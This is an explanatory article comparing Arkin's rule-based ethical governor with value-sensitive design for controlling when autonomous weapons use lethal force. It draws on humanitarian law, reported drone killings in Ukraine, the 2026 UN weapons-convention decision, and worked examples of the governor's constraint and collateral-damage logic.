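# Rule-Based and Value-Sensitive Design Approaches to Robots' Use of Lethal Force

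## The decisions a robot would have to make before using force

Rule-based design and value-sensitive design are two proposals for controlling when an armed robot uses force and how much harm it may do. Both apply to autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Armed forces have used simple autonomous weapons for over a century, such as mines, which explode when something touches them or comes near, without anyone choosing the victim. Cheap cameras and computers now let a small drone search a wide area for targets of a given type, which raises the question of which parts of a soldier's judgment such a machine would have to replace.

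### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), explains how weapons that fit the definition work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors pick up heat, shape, speed, sound or a radar signal, and it fires when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as one type of military vehicle. The person therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which vehicle or person will trigger a strike, or exactly where and when it will happen. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. It covers mines and the close-range systems that shoot down incoming missiles.

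The pilot of a remotely piloted drone watches its video over a radio link or a fibre-optic cable, picks a target and steers towards it. Many drones in Ukraine now fly the "last mile" by themselves after the pilot has picked the target. The ICRC excludes these drones from its definition of autonomous weapons, along with weapons that only navigate on their own, because a person still selects the target. A weapon with an off switch can still meet the definition. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. A commander can turn it off, but while it is on, it selects and engages targets by itself.

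Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view, which the US Defense Department shares. They object that it is too broad to be very useful, since it covers landmines and missile interceptors as well as new weapons. A UN expert group agreed on a definition in 2026 that adds loss of life as a condition. Lundgren and Wood consider that too broad as well, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill. Narrow definitions also have problems. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the term for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had none. The standard definition is adequate for discussing how a robot should use force, because it identifies the step that a person no longer takes.

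Armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator who can intervene. Under those conditions, people have settled most of the hard questions before they switch the weapon on. The International Committee of the Red Cross sees these limits loosening to allow more types of target and more kinds of surroundings.

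### One road, five decisions

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to patrol a road where the enemy is moving soldiers to the front in utility trucks requisitioned from civilians. Families fleeing the fighting drive the same model of truck along the same road. Before any strike, a person or machine has to decide whether the truck in view is a lawful target, whether force is needed now, which weapon to use, where to aim it, and how much harm to bystanders is acceptable. Each decision depends on different information, so an engineer has to separate them, even though a soldier may make them all together in a few seconds.

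A robot would have to decide whether its target is lawful under the duty of distinction, which allows attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by nature, largely regardless of context. A family's truck requisitioned to carry soldiers qualifies by use, but only while it carries them. Its shape and heat are the same when the family is using it, so a target profile built from them will match it then too. In case of doubt, Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of these rules, requires attackers to presume that people are civilians and that objects normally used for civilian purposes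 are civilian objects.

People are harder to classify than trucks because their legal status can depend on their intent, which a camera cannot record. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for private gain remains protected, but soldiers may attack one who steals them to help the other side, for as long as the act lasts.

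Soldiers who surrender, or who are defenceless because they are wounded, sick or unconscious, gain protection at once, and attacking them is unlawful. Suppose the drone has hit the truck and survivors are climbing out. One lays down a rifle and raises both hands, while another is about to raise a rifle and fire. The two movements can look alike in sensor readings. There is also no agreed sign of surrender to program in. Canada and the United States regard a white flag as an offer to talk, while France and Belgium regard it as surrender. Depending on the circumstances, forces that use weapons unable to recognise surrender or injury may also breach the ban on denying quarter (fighting on the basis that nobody shall survive).

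**Is force needed now?** Unlike police standards, the laws of war generally let soldiers attack enemy combatants who pose no immediate threat. But once the truck has dropped its soldiers and turned for home, destroying it is unlikely to bring any military advantage, and it is a civilian object again. Attackers must also cancel or pause an attack, where feasible, once they learn that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The drone therefore has to keep checking the truck after selecting it, for as long as it can still turn away.

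**Which weapon should the robot use, and where should it aim?** Both choices fall under precautions in attack, the duty to take all feasible steps to avoid or at least reduce harm to civilians. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military needs. Attackers must verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and, if several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least. On the road this could mean using a smaller warhead, striking on open ground a kilometre before the village, or not using the drone at all. In the ICRC's view, a commander who could feasibly use a weapon that lets a person intervene to spare civilians may have a duty to do so, and fitting the drone with a self-deactivation device does not by itself satisfy that duty.

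**How much harm to bystanders is acceptable?** Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage justifies. The assessment depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee, including indirect effects. If the target is a truck carrying soldiers across a bridge that also carries a town's water main, the loss of water counts. Both the expected harm and the military advantage can change. A car full of children may pull out to overtake the truck, and stopping the same soldiers is worth more on the eve of an assault than when they are on their way to a rest area.

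States also disagree about how much of an operation to weigh at once. Several hold that the advantage must come from the attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for a finite, concerted operation, such as several drones sent against radars to bring down one air-defence system. A drone that strikes whatever trucks turn up during a day has no such common objective, so each strike would have to be justified separately.

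Rules of engagement apply in addition to the law. They are a military's own orders on when, where and how its members may use force in a given mission, and they may be stricter than the law but cannot permit what it forbids. The commander might allow fire only at trucks heading towards the front, or require a call to headquarters before any strike near the bridge. Such orders can change from one mission to the next, so a robot that follows them needs a way to receive new ones. A military's standing rules can also restrict autonomy itself. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage of an attack.

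The ICRC holds that people, not robots, make these decisions in the legal sense. Those who plan, order and carry out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgment. In the ICRC's view, an attack begins when the weapon is activated, so the commander must be satisfied in advance that every strike the drone might make, over the whole area and period, will comply with the law. With families on the road in identical trucks, no commander could be satisfied of this, and launching the drone would be an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins, and that states disagree about how far existing law limits these weapons.

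It also argues that judgments about who is protected "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae or numerical values" that could go into a target profile. This claim is partly about perception, and better sensors and recognition software could weaken that part, since a future drone may well be able to tell raised hands from a raised rifle. But the claim is also about values. However good its cameras, the drone needs a standard for how many bystanders' deaths can be justified by destroying a truckload of soldiers, and a person has to supply that standard.

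### Two ways of controlling the decisions

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed putting a check inside the robot. His ethical governor is a software component that compares each lethal action the robot proposes with constraints, which are machine-readable rules drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If a rule forbids the action, the governor blocks or changes it. On the road, the drone's targeting software would propose a strike on the truck, and the governor would withhold fire unless the available information satisfied the rules. This check is attractive because it runs when the facts are most recent, long after the commander pressed the button. But it works only if somebody can write the rules down and the robot correctly perceives the facts to which they apply.

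Value-sensitive design starts earlier and covers more than the robot. Designers identify the people a technology will affect, find out what those people value, and turn the values into requirements for the weapon, its limits and its chain of command. In the road example, they would consult soldiers and commanders but also consider the families in the trucks, who will never operate the drone. The result might be a drone that can attack only tanks, one that shuts down after twenty minutes, or one that never leaves an operator's view. This approach depends on foresight and on someone deciding whose values prevail when they conflict.

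A designer can use both approaches, and a governor also has to be designed. The ICRC bases its proposals on law, but in effect they are closer to value-sensitive design. It proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, allowing only targets that are military by nature, and setting limits on area, duration and the presence of civilians. By contrast, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a report for The New York Times, mentions an argument by some experts that weapons should one day be required to carry AI, because an ordinary shell cannot detect what it will hit.

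### Reported killings and the UN decision of November 2026

Two incidents in Ukraine dominate the discussion, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The attack and the deaths are established, but the finding that the drone was choosing its own target comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators whom Kramer interviewed. They say operators programmed it to fly to the station and pick out an object it had been trained to recognise, most likely a propane tank. They cite the lack of any antenna and unencrypted code that, they say, listed the types of target. Reporters photographed minicomputers in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia, which makes the minicomputers, confirmed the model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026),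 a summary by the Russian exile news outlet, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in Kramer's article.

Even according to the Ukrainian account, the drone did not select its victims, but hit a wall on the way and exploded near them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators had chosen "a target category, not a victim". Local air-defence officials say that Russia has been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps. If they are right, the decisive wrong was people's decision, before launch, to aim at such objects, and a governor programmed with those people's rules would not have stopped it.

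The other incident is older, and the evidence for it is weaker. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that a 2024 trial sent drones to the front, with no video or other link, to target everything in a set area. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that "everything it sees will be killed". Small Wars Journal reports that ten drones were used and two Russian soldiers killed, but adds "if true". Two months later, the journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the test as unconfirmed. Press accounts still conflict. In November, Mathis (2026) wrote in *The United Nations aims to curb 'killer robots'* that AI-assisted drones in Ukraine and Gaza had remained under human control.

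On 21 November 2026, the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, agreed in Geneva to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) attributes this wording to the conference president, Julien Thoni, who said that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for a group that campaigns for a treaty, reports that Russia was the country holding out and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was dropped from the draft in the same early hours.

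The decision does not settle whether the instrument will be binding. A majority of states wanted it to be, but the United States and Russia were reluctant, and the convention's consensus rule lets a single state block the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) accordingly describes the outcome as an extension of discussions. States also have not settled which weapons the instrument would forbid and which it would only regulate, but Thoni expects them to do so over the next two years of work.

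## How the ethical governor permits or blocks an attack

Arkin designed the ethical governor because he believes that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do in the same circumstances, though not perfectly. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire while it is unsure of a target, even if the delay gets it destroyed. It can carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It feels neither fear nor anger. It need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin cites as a partial cause of the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot serving alongside soldiers could also report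 their violations, and its presence alone might deter some.

His main evidence about soldiers is an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines that the US Army Surgeon General's office ran in Iraq in 2006. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or by needlessly damaging property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. Seventeen per cent agreed with treating all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 44% of marines and 41% of soldiers would allow torture if it saved a comrade's life.

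These figures support Arkin's case less directly than they seem to. The mistreatment question covered blows and damaged property, and a component that checks lethal fire would prevent neither. None of the findings he lists is a rate of unlawful killing, which is the rate a robot would have to lower. He also cites a study of Vietnam veterans that comes closer to measuring this, but it counts men who had seen atrocities together with men who had taken part in killing noncombatants.

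Soldiers' conduct can also improve. *Engaged Leadership and Battlefield Ethics*, a paper on US troops in Iraq, identifies low levels of training and poor unit discipline as key indicators of misconduct. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes the Army's acting surgeon general as saying that, with good leadership, people who have a bad thought "don't act on that thought". A fair test would therefore compare the robot with well-led soldiers.

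The comparison also assumes that the robot perceives its surroundings about as well as a soldier does. A robot's lack of fear helps when it is unsure, because it can wait, but not when its recognition software mistakes a farmer's hoe for a rifle with high confidence. Arkin lists developing software that can tell combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

### A check between the plan and the weapon

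Arkin built a prototype of the governor in 2009 with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at Georgia Tech. His final report to the US Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes the wider project as giving a robot an artificial "conscience". The name "governor" comes from the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them running within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that decides what the robot will do and the hardware that carries it out, so engineers can add it to an existing robot.

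Call the set of all lethal responses open to the robot *P*<sub>lethal</sub>, and the subset that the rules permit *P*<sub>ethical</sub>. When the control software proposes a lethal response *ρ*, the governor applies this function:

*G*(*ρ*) = *ρ* if *ρ* is in *P*<sub>ethical</sub>; otherwise *G*(*ρ*) = ∅

The symbol ∅ is the null response, in which the robot takes no lethal action. The governor then notifies the planning software and the operator so that either can look for another option. It can also change the weapon or the aim point before allowing an attack. Nobody could list the members of *P*<sub>ethical</sub> in advance, because the list would have to cover every situation the robot might face. The constraints define the set indirectly, since a response belongs to it only if it passes every check.

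Each constraint is a small record. The one below, from the prototype, protects cultural property.

| Field | Purpose | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Whether the rule forbids or requires lethal action | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | Label for the operator | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
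| Full description | The underlying legal rule or order | Ban on attacking cultural property, such as buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Logical form | The condition the software evaluates | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

Another field groups constraints by principle, such as military necessity or proportionality, so that the software can apply them in order. The origin and the descriptions are for people to read and do not affect whether the robot fires.

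The governor keeps its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds those that persist across missions, chiefly the laws of war, and changing them takes "two-key" permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. In the road example, the commander's order to fire only at trucks heading towards the front would go there. The laws of war supply only prohibitions, so every constraint that requires the robot to fire comes from the rules of engagement, which the force's own commanders set. The "active" field lets commanders switch rules on and off between missions, but it also lets an operator override the rules.

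In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin said that armed robots should be given only the rules relevant to a narrow task, such as clearing a building or countering a sniper. He never tried to encode all of the law. He would use the robots only in high-intensity war between states, not in counterinsurgency, where fighters live among civilians.

### From sensor readings to true or false

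The governor has no sensors of its own, so it relies on the robot's perception software. For each possible target, the software supplies a pair (*p*, *λ*), where *p* is a class such as "combatant" or "noncombatant" and *λ* is a measure of certainty. Before the mission, people set a threshold *τ* for each class, and the robot may not attack a target while *λ* is below *τ*. If the commander on the road requires a certainty of 0.95 before the drone treats a truck as a troop carrier, the drone must hold fire at 0.90, but it could fly lower for a better view and try again.

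How well the threshold protects civilians depends on the mix of traffic on the road. Suppose 95% of troop trucks and, by mistake, 5% of family trucks reach the threshold. If 100 troop trucks and 900 family trucks pass, the software will clear 95 troop trucks and 45 family trucks for attack, so about a third of the trucks it clears will be carrying families. Engineers testing the same software on a road used mainly by the military would see a much smaller share of mistakes among the trucks it cleared.

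The governor then combines the target's class with maps, mission boundaries and any outside intelligence to produce logical assertions, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission's orders allow attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It posts these to a shared store, the "evidence blackboard", and recalculates them each time the control software proposes an action. The assertions leave out the degree of certainty, so a truck identified with a certainty of 0.96 and one identified with 0.999 both produce TargetDiscriminated, and the rules apply to both in the same way.

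### The order of the checks

The governor's algorithm runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility. It then performs four checks.

1. Has the perception software identified the target with enough certainty? If not, the robot holds fire.
2. Is every active prohibition false? If even one is true, the robot holds fire.
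3. Is at least one active obligation true? If none is, the robot holds fire and continues its mission.
4. Is there a weapon and a release position that keep the expected harm within the permitted level? If there is, the robot attacks.

With *D* for sufficient identification, *F* for the prohibitions and *O* for the obligations, the first three checks amount to one formula:

*D* AND (NOT *F*<sub>1</sub>) AND … AND (NOT *F*<sub>m</sub>) AND (*O*<sub>1</sub> OR … OR *O*<sub>n</sub>)

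Under the formula, a single prohibition that applies blocks an attack however many obligations favour it, and a robot with no obligations in its memory can never fire. If the commander orders attacks only on trucks carrying soldiers to the front, the drone will not attack an empty truck returning home, even if no rule protects it. The philosopher Don Howard, who defends Arkin in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, regards this default of not firing as a central safeguard. He also points out that another military could build the same machine to fire by default.

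The law lets soldiers attack a lawful target without an order that specifically requires it, but the governor does not let the robot do this. The governor also allows less mercy than the law, which lets a soldier spare an enemy he may lawfully kill. The prototype has no category for optional attacks, so once an obligation applies and no prohibition does, it will fire if it can find an acceptable weapon and position.

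The default also protects better against uncertainty about the target than against missing information about its surroundings. A target that the software cannot identify fails the first check. But if no map shows a small mosque nearby and no sensor recognises it, the blackboard will contain no assertion about it. The prohibition on firing near mosques then evaluates to false, and the attack can go ahead, unless the programmers have made missing information a reason to stop.

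### The funeral in the cemetery

Arkin and his colleagues tested the prototype in MissionLab, their laboratory's robot simulator. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft flies a set route with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. Its orders allow it to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. In the first zone, it finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. For the test, the control software proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies, including this group.

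The governor generates assertions that include Target Is a Muster (a gathering of soldiers), Target Is Discriminated, Target Within Killzone and Target In Proximity of a Cultural Landmark. It retrieves the active constraints and evaluates them as follows.

| Check | Relevant facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient identification | Target Is Discriminated | Passed |
| Prohibition: no attacks outside the mission's boundaries | Target Within Killzone | False, so no block |
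| Prohibition: no attacks on civilian hospitals | The only hospital is in the other kill zone | False, so no block |
| Prohibition: no attacks near cultural property | Target Is Discriminated; Target In Proximity of a Cultural Landmark | True, so the attack is blocked |
| Obligations | None needed | Not reached |
| Choice of weapon and position | None needed | Not reached |

When a constraint blocks an attack, the rule-checking software sends a suppression message to the "lethality permitter", the gate between the control software and the weapons. The aircraft resumes its route, and the planning software receives the name of the constraint.

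The constraint that stopped this attack is more cautious than the law it came from. The laws of war forbid attacks on cultural property, but enemy soldiers near a protected building remain lawful targets, subject to precautions and proportionality. The constraint's full description contains the legal ban, but its logical form tests how close the target is to a landmark. This test is simple to compute, but someone has to decide what distance counts as near and whether a cemetery counts as a landmark. An enemy who learned of the rule could also gather beside mosques for safety. The constraint doesn't take the mourners into account either, so if civilians had come to the funeral, it would have protected them only because they were near a landmark.

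Howard compares this scenario with the US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. He argues that a drone built on Arkin's model would not have fired on its own, because its rules would have included the coordinates of hospitals and its software could have spotted a large red cross on a roof. A human operator could still have overridden it. The argument is persuasive for buildings at known locations, if someone loads the right coordinates and the aircraft navigates accurately. It is less persuasive for people, because they move and their legal status can change in seconds.

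### Who decides that a person has surrendered?

For this reason, critics object that the governor leaves out the hardest moral judgments. A rule against shooting a soldier who has surrendered is easy to encode, since its logical form could be the single term TargetSurrendered, but it is hard to tell whether the soldier in front of the camera has surrendered. The same is true of rules that depend on whether a soldier is too badly wounded to fight or whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting. The prototype's algorithm does contain a branch for targets who have surrendered or been wounded, which reclassifies them as noncombatants and calls friendly forces to take them prisoner. But it receives the fact of surrender, like every other fact, from the perception software.

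Arkin's team acknowledged this dependence. Their design assumes that a robot can discriminate between targets accurately, and measure its uncertainty, despite the confusion of battle, which they called a major assumption. In the cemetery test, the simulation supplied the fact that the group were enemy soldiers. The test therefore shows that the rules work on correct information, but not how often a real robot would have it. Arkin told Weng that the prototype was a proof of concept he never intended for the field.

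He replies to the objection partly by predicting that sensors will improve and partly by designing the robot to hold fire when it remains uncertain. He also argues that commanders should send it only on missions where identification is fairly easy. Howard adds that the limits of recognition are an empirical question, and that some tasks are much easier than others. Britain's Brimstone missile, which can select its own target within a set area, needs only to distinguish between categories of vehicle, such as tanks and passenger cars. A robot guarding a checkpoint would need to make much finer distinctions.

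Learned recognition also weakens one of Arkin's reasons for choosing logic. He told Weng that explicit rules, unlike neural networks, let a system explain its reasoning to a person. But ethical decisions often depend on how a system classifies things, and Spiegel (2024) notes in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that people find it increasingly hard to trace how deep-learning software arrives at its classifications. A governor with such software could report that it blocked an attack because the target had surrendered, but could not explain why the recognition network had classified the movement as surrender.

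### What recognition software could do in 2025 and 2026

Drones have become much better at finding and following objects since Arkin's prototype. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described in June 2025 how machine vision lets a drone store a target's image and track it as it moves. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that automatic target recognition now works at up to two kilometres, and that autonomous navigation raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. However, the hit rate measures whether drones reach their targets, so an accurate strike on a truck full of civilians also counts as a hit.

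The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, found in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that AI mostly handles separate functions, such as recognition, tracking and navigation. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, and has continued to do so despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian analysts found no components for operator control in the drones they examined, but enough computing power to run recognition software on board. Armed forces may therefore let machines select targets before they reach the accuracy that Arkin assumed.

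Better recognition may not reduce civilian deaths, even when people make the final decision. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of AI for targeting in Somalia under Project Maven and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction. The version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, adds that there is no evidence of more accurate targeting. The finding does not prove that AI caused the rise, and Maven had no governor, but it counts against assuming that forces will use better recognition to spare civilians.

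None of this evidence measures how well a machine recognises surrender, wounds or participation in the fighting. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, is more optimistic about these tasks than most critics, because in his view the law requires less than they suppose. Soldiers who surrender must express their intention clearly, so a machine only has to recognise actions such as laying down a weapon and raising both hands. Wood reports that some systems already recognise such patterns. Where fighters wear no uniform, a robot could treat everyone as a civilian until someone aims or fires a weapon. Wood accepts that this rule would miss lookouts, people carrying supplies and people directing mortar fire by telephone, all of whom the law may allow soldiers to attack. Those errors would spare people, which fits Arkin's preference for holding fire.

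Wood also describes errors that would lead a machine to kill civilians. He imagines a choice between bombing an enemy command centre in a city and sending in a small armed drone. The drone's software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five of the civilians inside. The bomb would kill everyone in the building. Wood argues that using the drone would be lawful, because the commander is directing it at a military target, and that the law would require the commander to choose it over the bomb.

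A governor aboard that drone would not protect the cleaner with the mop. The recognition software would identify the cleaner as an armed combatant with enough certainty, no prohibition would apply, an obligation would, and the governor would permit the shot. Its records would show that the robot had followed every rule. In Wood's example, any protection the civilians have comes from the commander's choice of the drone over the bomb.

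### Armed soldiers who may be out of combat

Even if a robot's recognition were perfect, people would still disagree about what it should look for. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who is, or should be recognised as, *hors de combat* (out of combat). This covers soldiers who surrender or are incapacitated, as well as anyone "in the power of an adverse Party". All of them lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, Umbrello and Wood (2021) argue that more people are in the enemy's power, and therefore protected, than soldiers usually suppose.

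Umbrello and Wood imagine a column of tanks in the desert that meets a platoon of enemy infantry armed only with rifles. The infantry have not surrendered and none are wounded, but they cannot damage a tank and appear to have no radio to call for help. Umbrello and Wood argue that these soldiers are out of combat with respect to the tanks, whose crews should not attack them. If the tanks are escorting foot soldiers, the same platoon, with the same weapons and behaviour, becomes a lawful target because its rifles can kill the escorted men.

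In one example, an autonomous Reaper drone on its way to attack an insurgent leader passes over heavily armed fighters isolated in the hills. They cannot harm the drone, so it should arguably leave them alone. If it is protecting a team of Navy SEALs travelling by road below, it may attack the fighters. Identifying every rifle perfectly would not be enough to decide whether to attack, because the decision also depends on who is accompanying the drone and what they are vulnerable to.

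Umbrello and Wood accept that people can reasonably disagree about when one side is in the other's power. Many lawyers would regard the riflemen as lawful targets throughout, since soldiers do not lose that status by being outmatched. Wood later took a narrower view, arguing in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that an enemy is defenceless only if captured or incapacitated, because even an unarmed person can kill. Whoever writes the constraints has to choose between these readings, and the choice determines whether the governor permits an attack on the riflemen.

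The governor's logic could express either reading. For the broader one, a programmer could add a prohibition on attacking people who can harm neither friendly forces nor civilians, and supply the robot with information about both sides. The question of codifiability is whether such a rule could cover every case without further judgment. Umbrello and Wood doubt that a single standard would work even for one type of weapon, and want commanders to be able to change it during operations. In their example, enemy fighters in a city under attack remain dangerous to civilians even when they cannot hurt the attackers. After the city falls, many more of the people in it are in the attackers' power, and control of a district can change from one day to the next. The commander can enter new rules for each district in the governor's short-term memory, but somebody has to notice that a district has changed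 hands and enter the rule before the robot arrives.

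## How the governor chooses the weapon and the harm it accepts

The governor's first three checks determine whether the robot may attack a target, but not how much force it uses. An aircraft can attack the same convoy with a machine gun or a 500-pound bomb. In the fourth check, the governor searches for a weapon and a release position (where the aircraft fires or drops it) whose expected harm is acceptable. This check is Arkin's version of proportionality, and somebody has to choose the numbers it depends on.

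### The search through weapons and positions

A component called the collateral damage estimator runs the search. For each weapon, it stores the likelihood of putting a given type of target out of action, and the distances from the impact within which the weapon would harm combatants, noncombatants and buildings. The prototype's figures for a convoy of two to four vehicles are below. Arkin's team invented them for the demonstration, and they do not describe the real weapons.

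| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Combatant radius | Noncombatant radius | Structural damage radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

On these figures, the bomb endangers bystanders over more than a square kilometre, an area 10,000 times the Hellfire's. The noncombatant radius is always double the combatant radius, so the estimator predicts civilian casualties at distances where it does not count the weapon as effective against soldiers.

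The estimator applies these radii to the robot's data about its surroundings. It predicts civilian, enemy and friendly casualties and damage to buildings, and combines them into one figure, which the designers called "carnage". To combine them, the programmers have to decide how much weight a wrecked house gets relative to a death, so they have made a moral choice before military advantage is considered.

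Circles drawn around an impact also leave out indirect harm. A strike on the bridge in the road example could cut off a town's water. In the simulation in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025), a team plans to suppress an air-defence network without firing on it, and the collateral damage is civilian fibre-optic outages.

The search runs as follows.

1. Take the weapon that is most effective against this target.
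2. Go through the release positions from which it would neutralise the target, and discard any that would break a prohibition.
3. Among the remaining positions, keep the one with the least carnage.
4. If that carnage is acceptable for a target of this importance, stop and attack.
5. If it is too high, or no position remains, move to a less effective weapon and return to step 2. If there are no more weapons, hold fire.

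A second table defines "acceptable". Its rows are levels of "military necessity", which in the prototype means the target's priority on a scale from 1 to 5. In law, the term means that force must serve a legitimate military purpose. The entries in this table are hypothetical too.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
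| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Levels 3 and 4 have identical entries, so the distinction between them has no effect. Level 5 is more troubling because it permits even high collateral damage, and the table sets no ceiling on "high". No number of civilian deaths would by itself stop an attack on a top-priority target, although the legal rule makes no exception for such targets.

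### A convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi

In a second test, the aircraft from the cemetery scenario finds an enemy convoy in its other kill zone. A hospital stands close by to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north, and a stationary taxi to the south. The aircraft has identified the convoy with enough certainty. No prohibition rules out the attack at this stage, and the order "Enemy convoys must be engaged" creates the obligation to attack. The mission's necessity level is 2, so the table permits only low collateral damage.

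The governor starts its search with the GBU-12. It discards some release positions because the blast would damage the hospital, which would break the prohibition on damaging medical facilities. It discards others because the blast would damage the apartment building. No prohibition protects that building, but the harm would exceed what the target's importance allows. The governor then finds a position that leaves both buildings standing. No position removes the danger to the taxi, and the governor approves the attack even though whoever is inside may die.

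The governor protects the hospital however important the convoy is, but it protects the apartment building only because the convoy matters little. At level 5, the same table would permit a bomb that wrecked the building. At level 2, the governor doesn't protect the people in the taxi as long as their deaths count as "low" damage. If the programmers had defined "low" as broken windows and no deaths, the governor would have rejected the bomb.

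Sparing a building does not guarantee its residents' safety either. The governor checks whether the apartment building falls within the 500-foot radius for structural damage, but the bomb endangers noncombatants out to 2,000 feet. The residents' safety therefore depends on the casualty estimate, which requires the robot to have a rough count of the people at home.

Suppose headquarters rates the convoy at level 1 and still orders the aircraft to attack it. The table now permits no collateral damage. Every position for the bomb endangers the taxi, so the search moves down to the Hellfire missile, which has a noncombatant radius of 20 feet. If the taxi is 60 feet from the nearest truck, the governor approves the missile, which has a 20% chance of stopping the convoy. If the taxi is wedged between two trucks, the governor rejects the missile too, and the aircraft holds fire because it carries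 nothing weaker. An aircraft with a chain gun might use it, with a 2% chance of success.

The table is flawed because it bases the permitted harm on the target's importance without accounting for how likely the weapon is to work. At level 2, the governor would accept the same low damage from a chain gun that will almost certainly fail as from a bomb that will probably succeed. Yet a 2% chance of stopping a convoy offers very little advantage to weigh against civilian harm. A programmer could correct this by lowering the necessity level for shots that are unlikely to succeed.

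### Acceptable harm is not always the least harm

At level 2, the governor never evaluated the Hellfire, which would probably have spared the taxi. The search starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one with an acceptable position. It therefore finds the least harmful position for that weapon, but does not compare the harm that different weapons would do.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that precaution is a separate duty from proportionality under Additional Protocol I. A proportionate attack can still breach the duty of precaution if the attackers had a practical way of harming fewer people.

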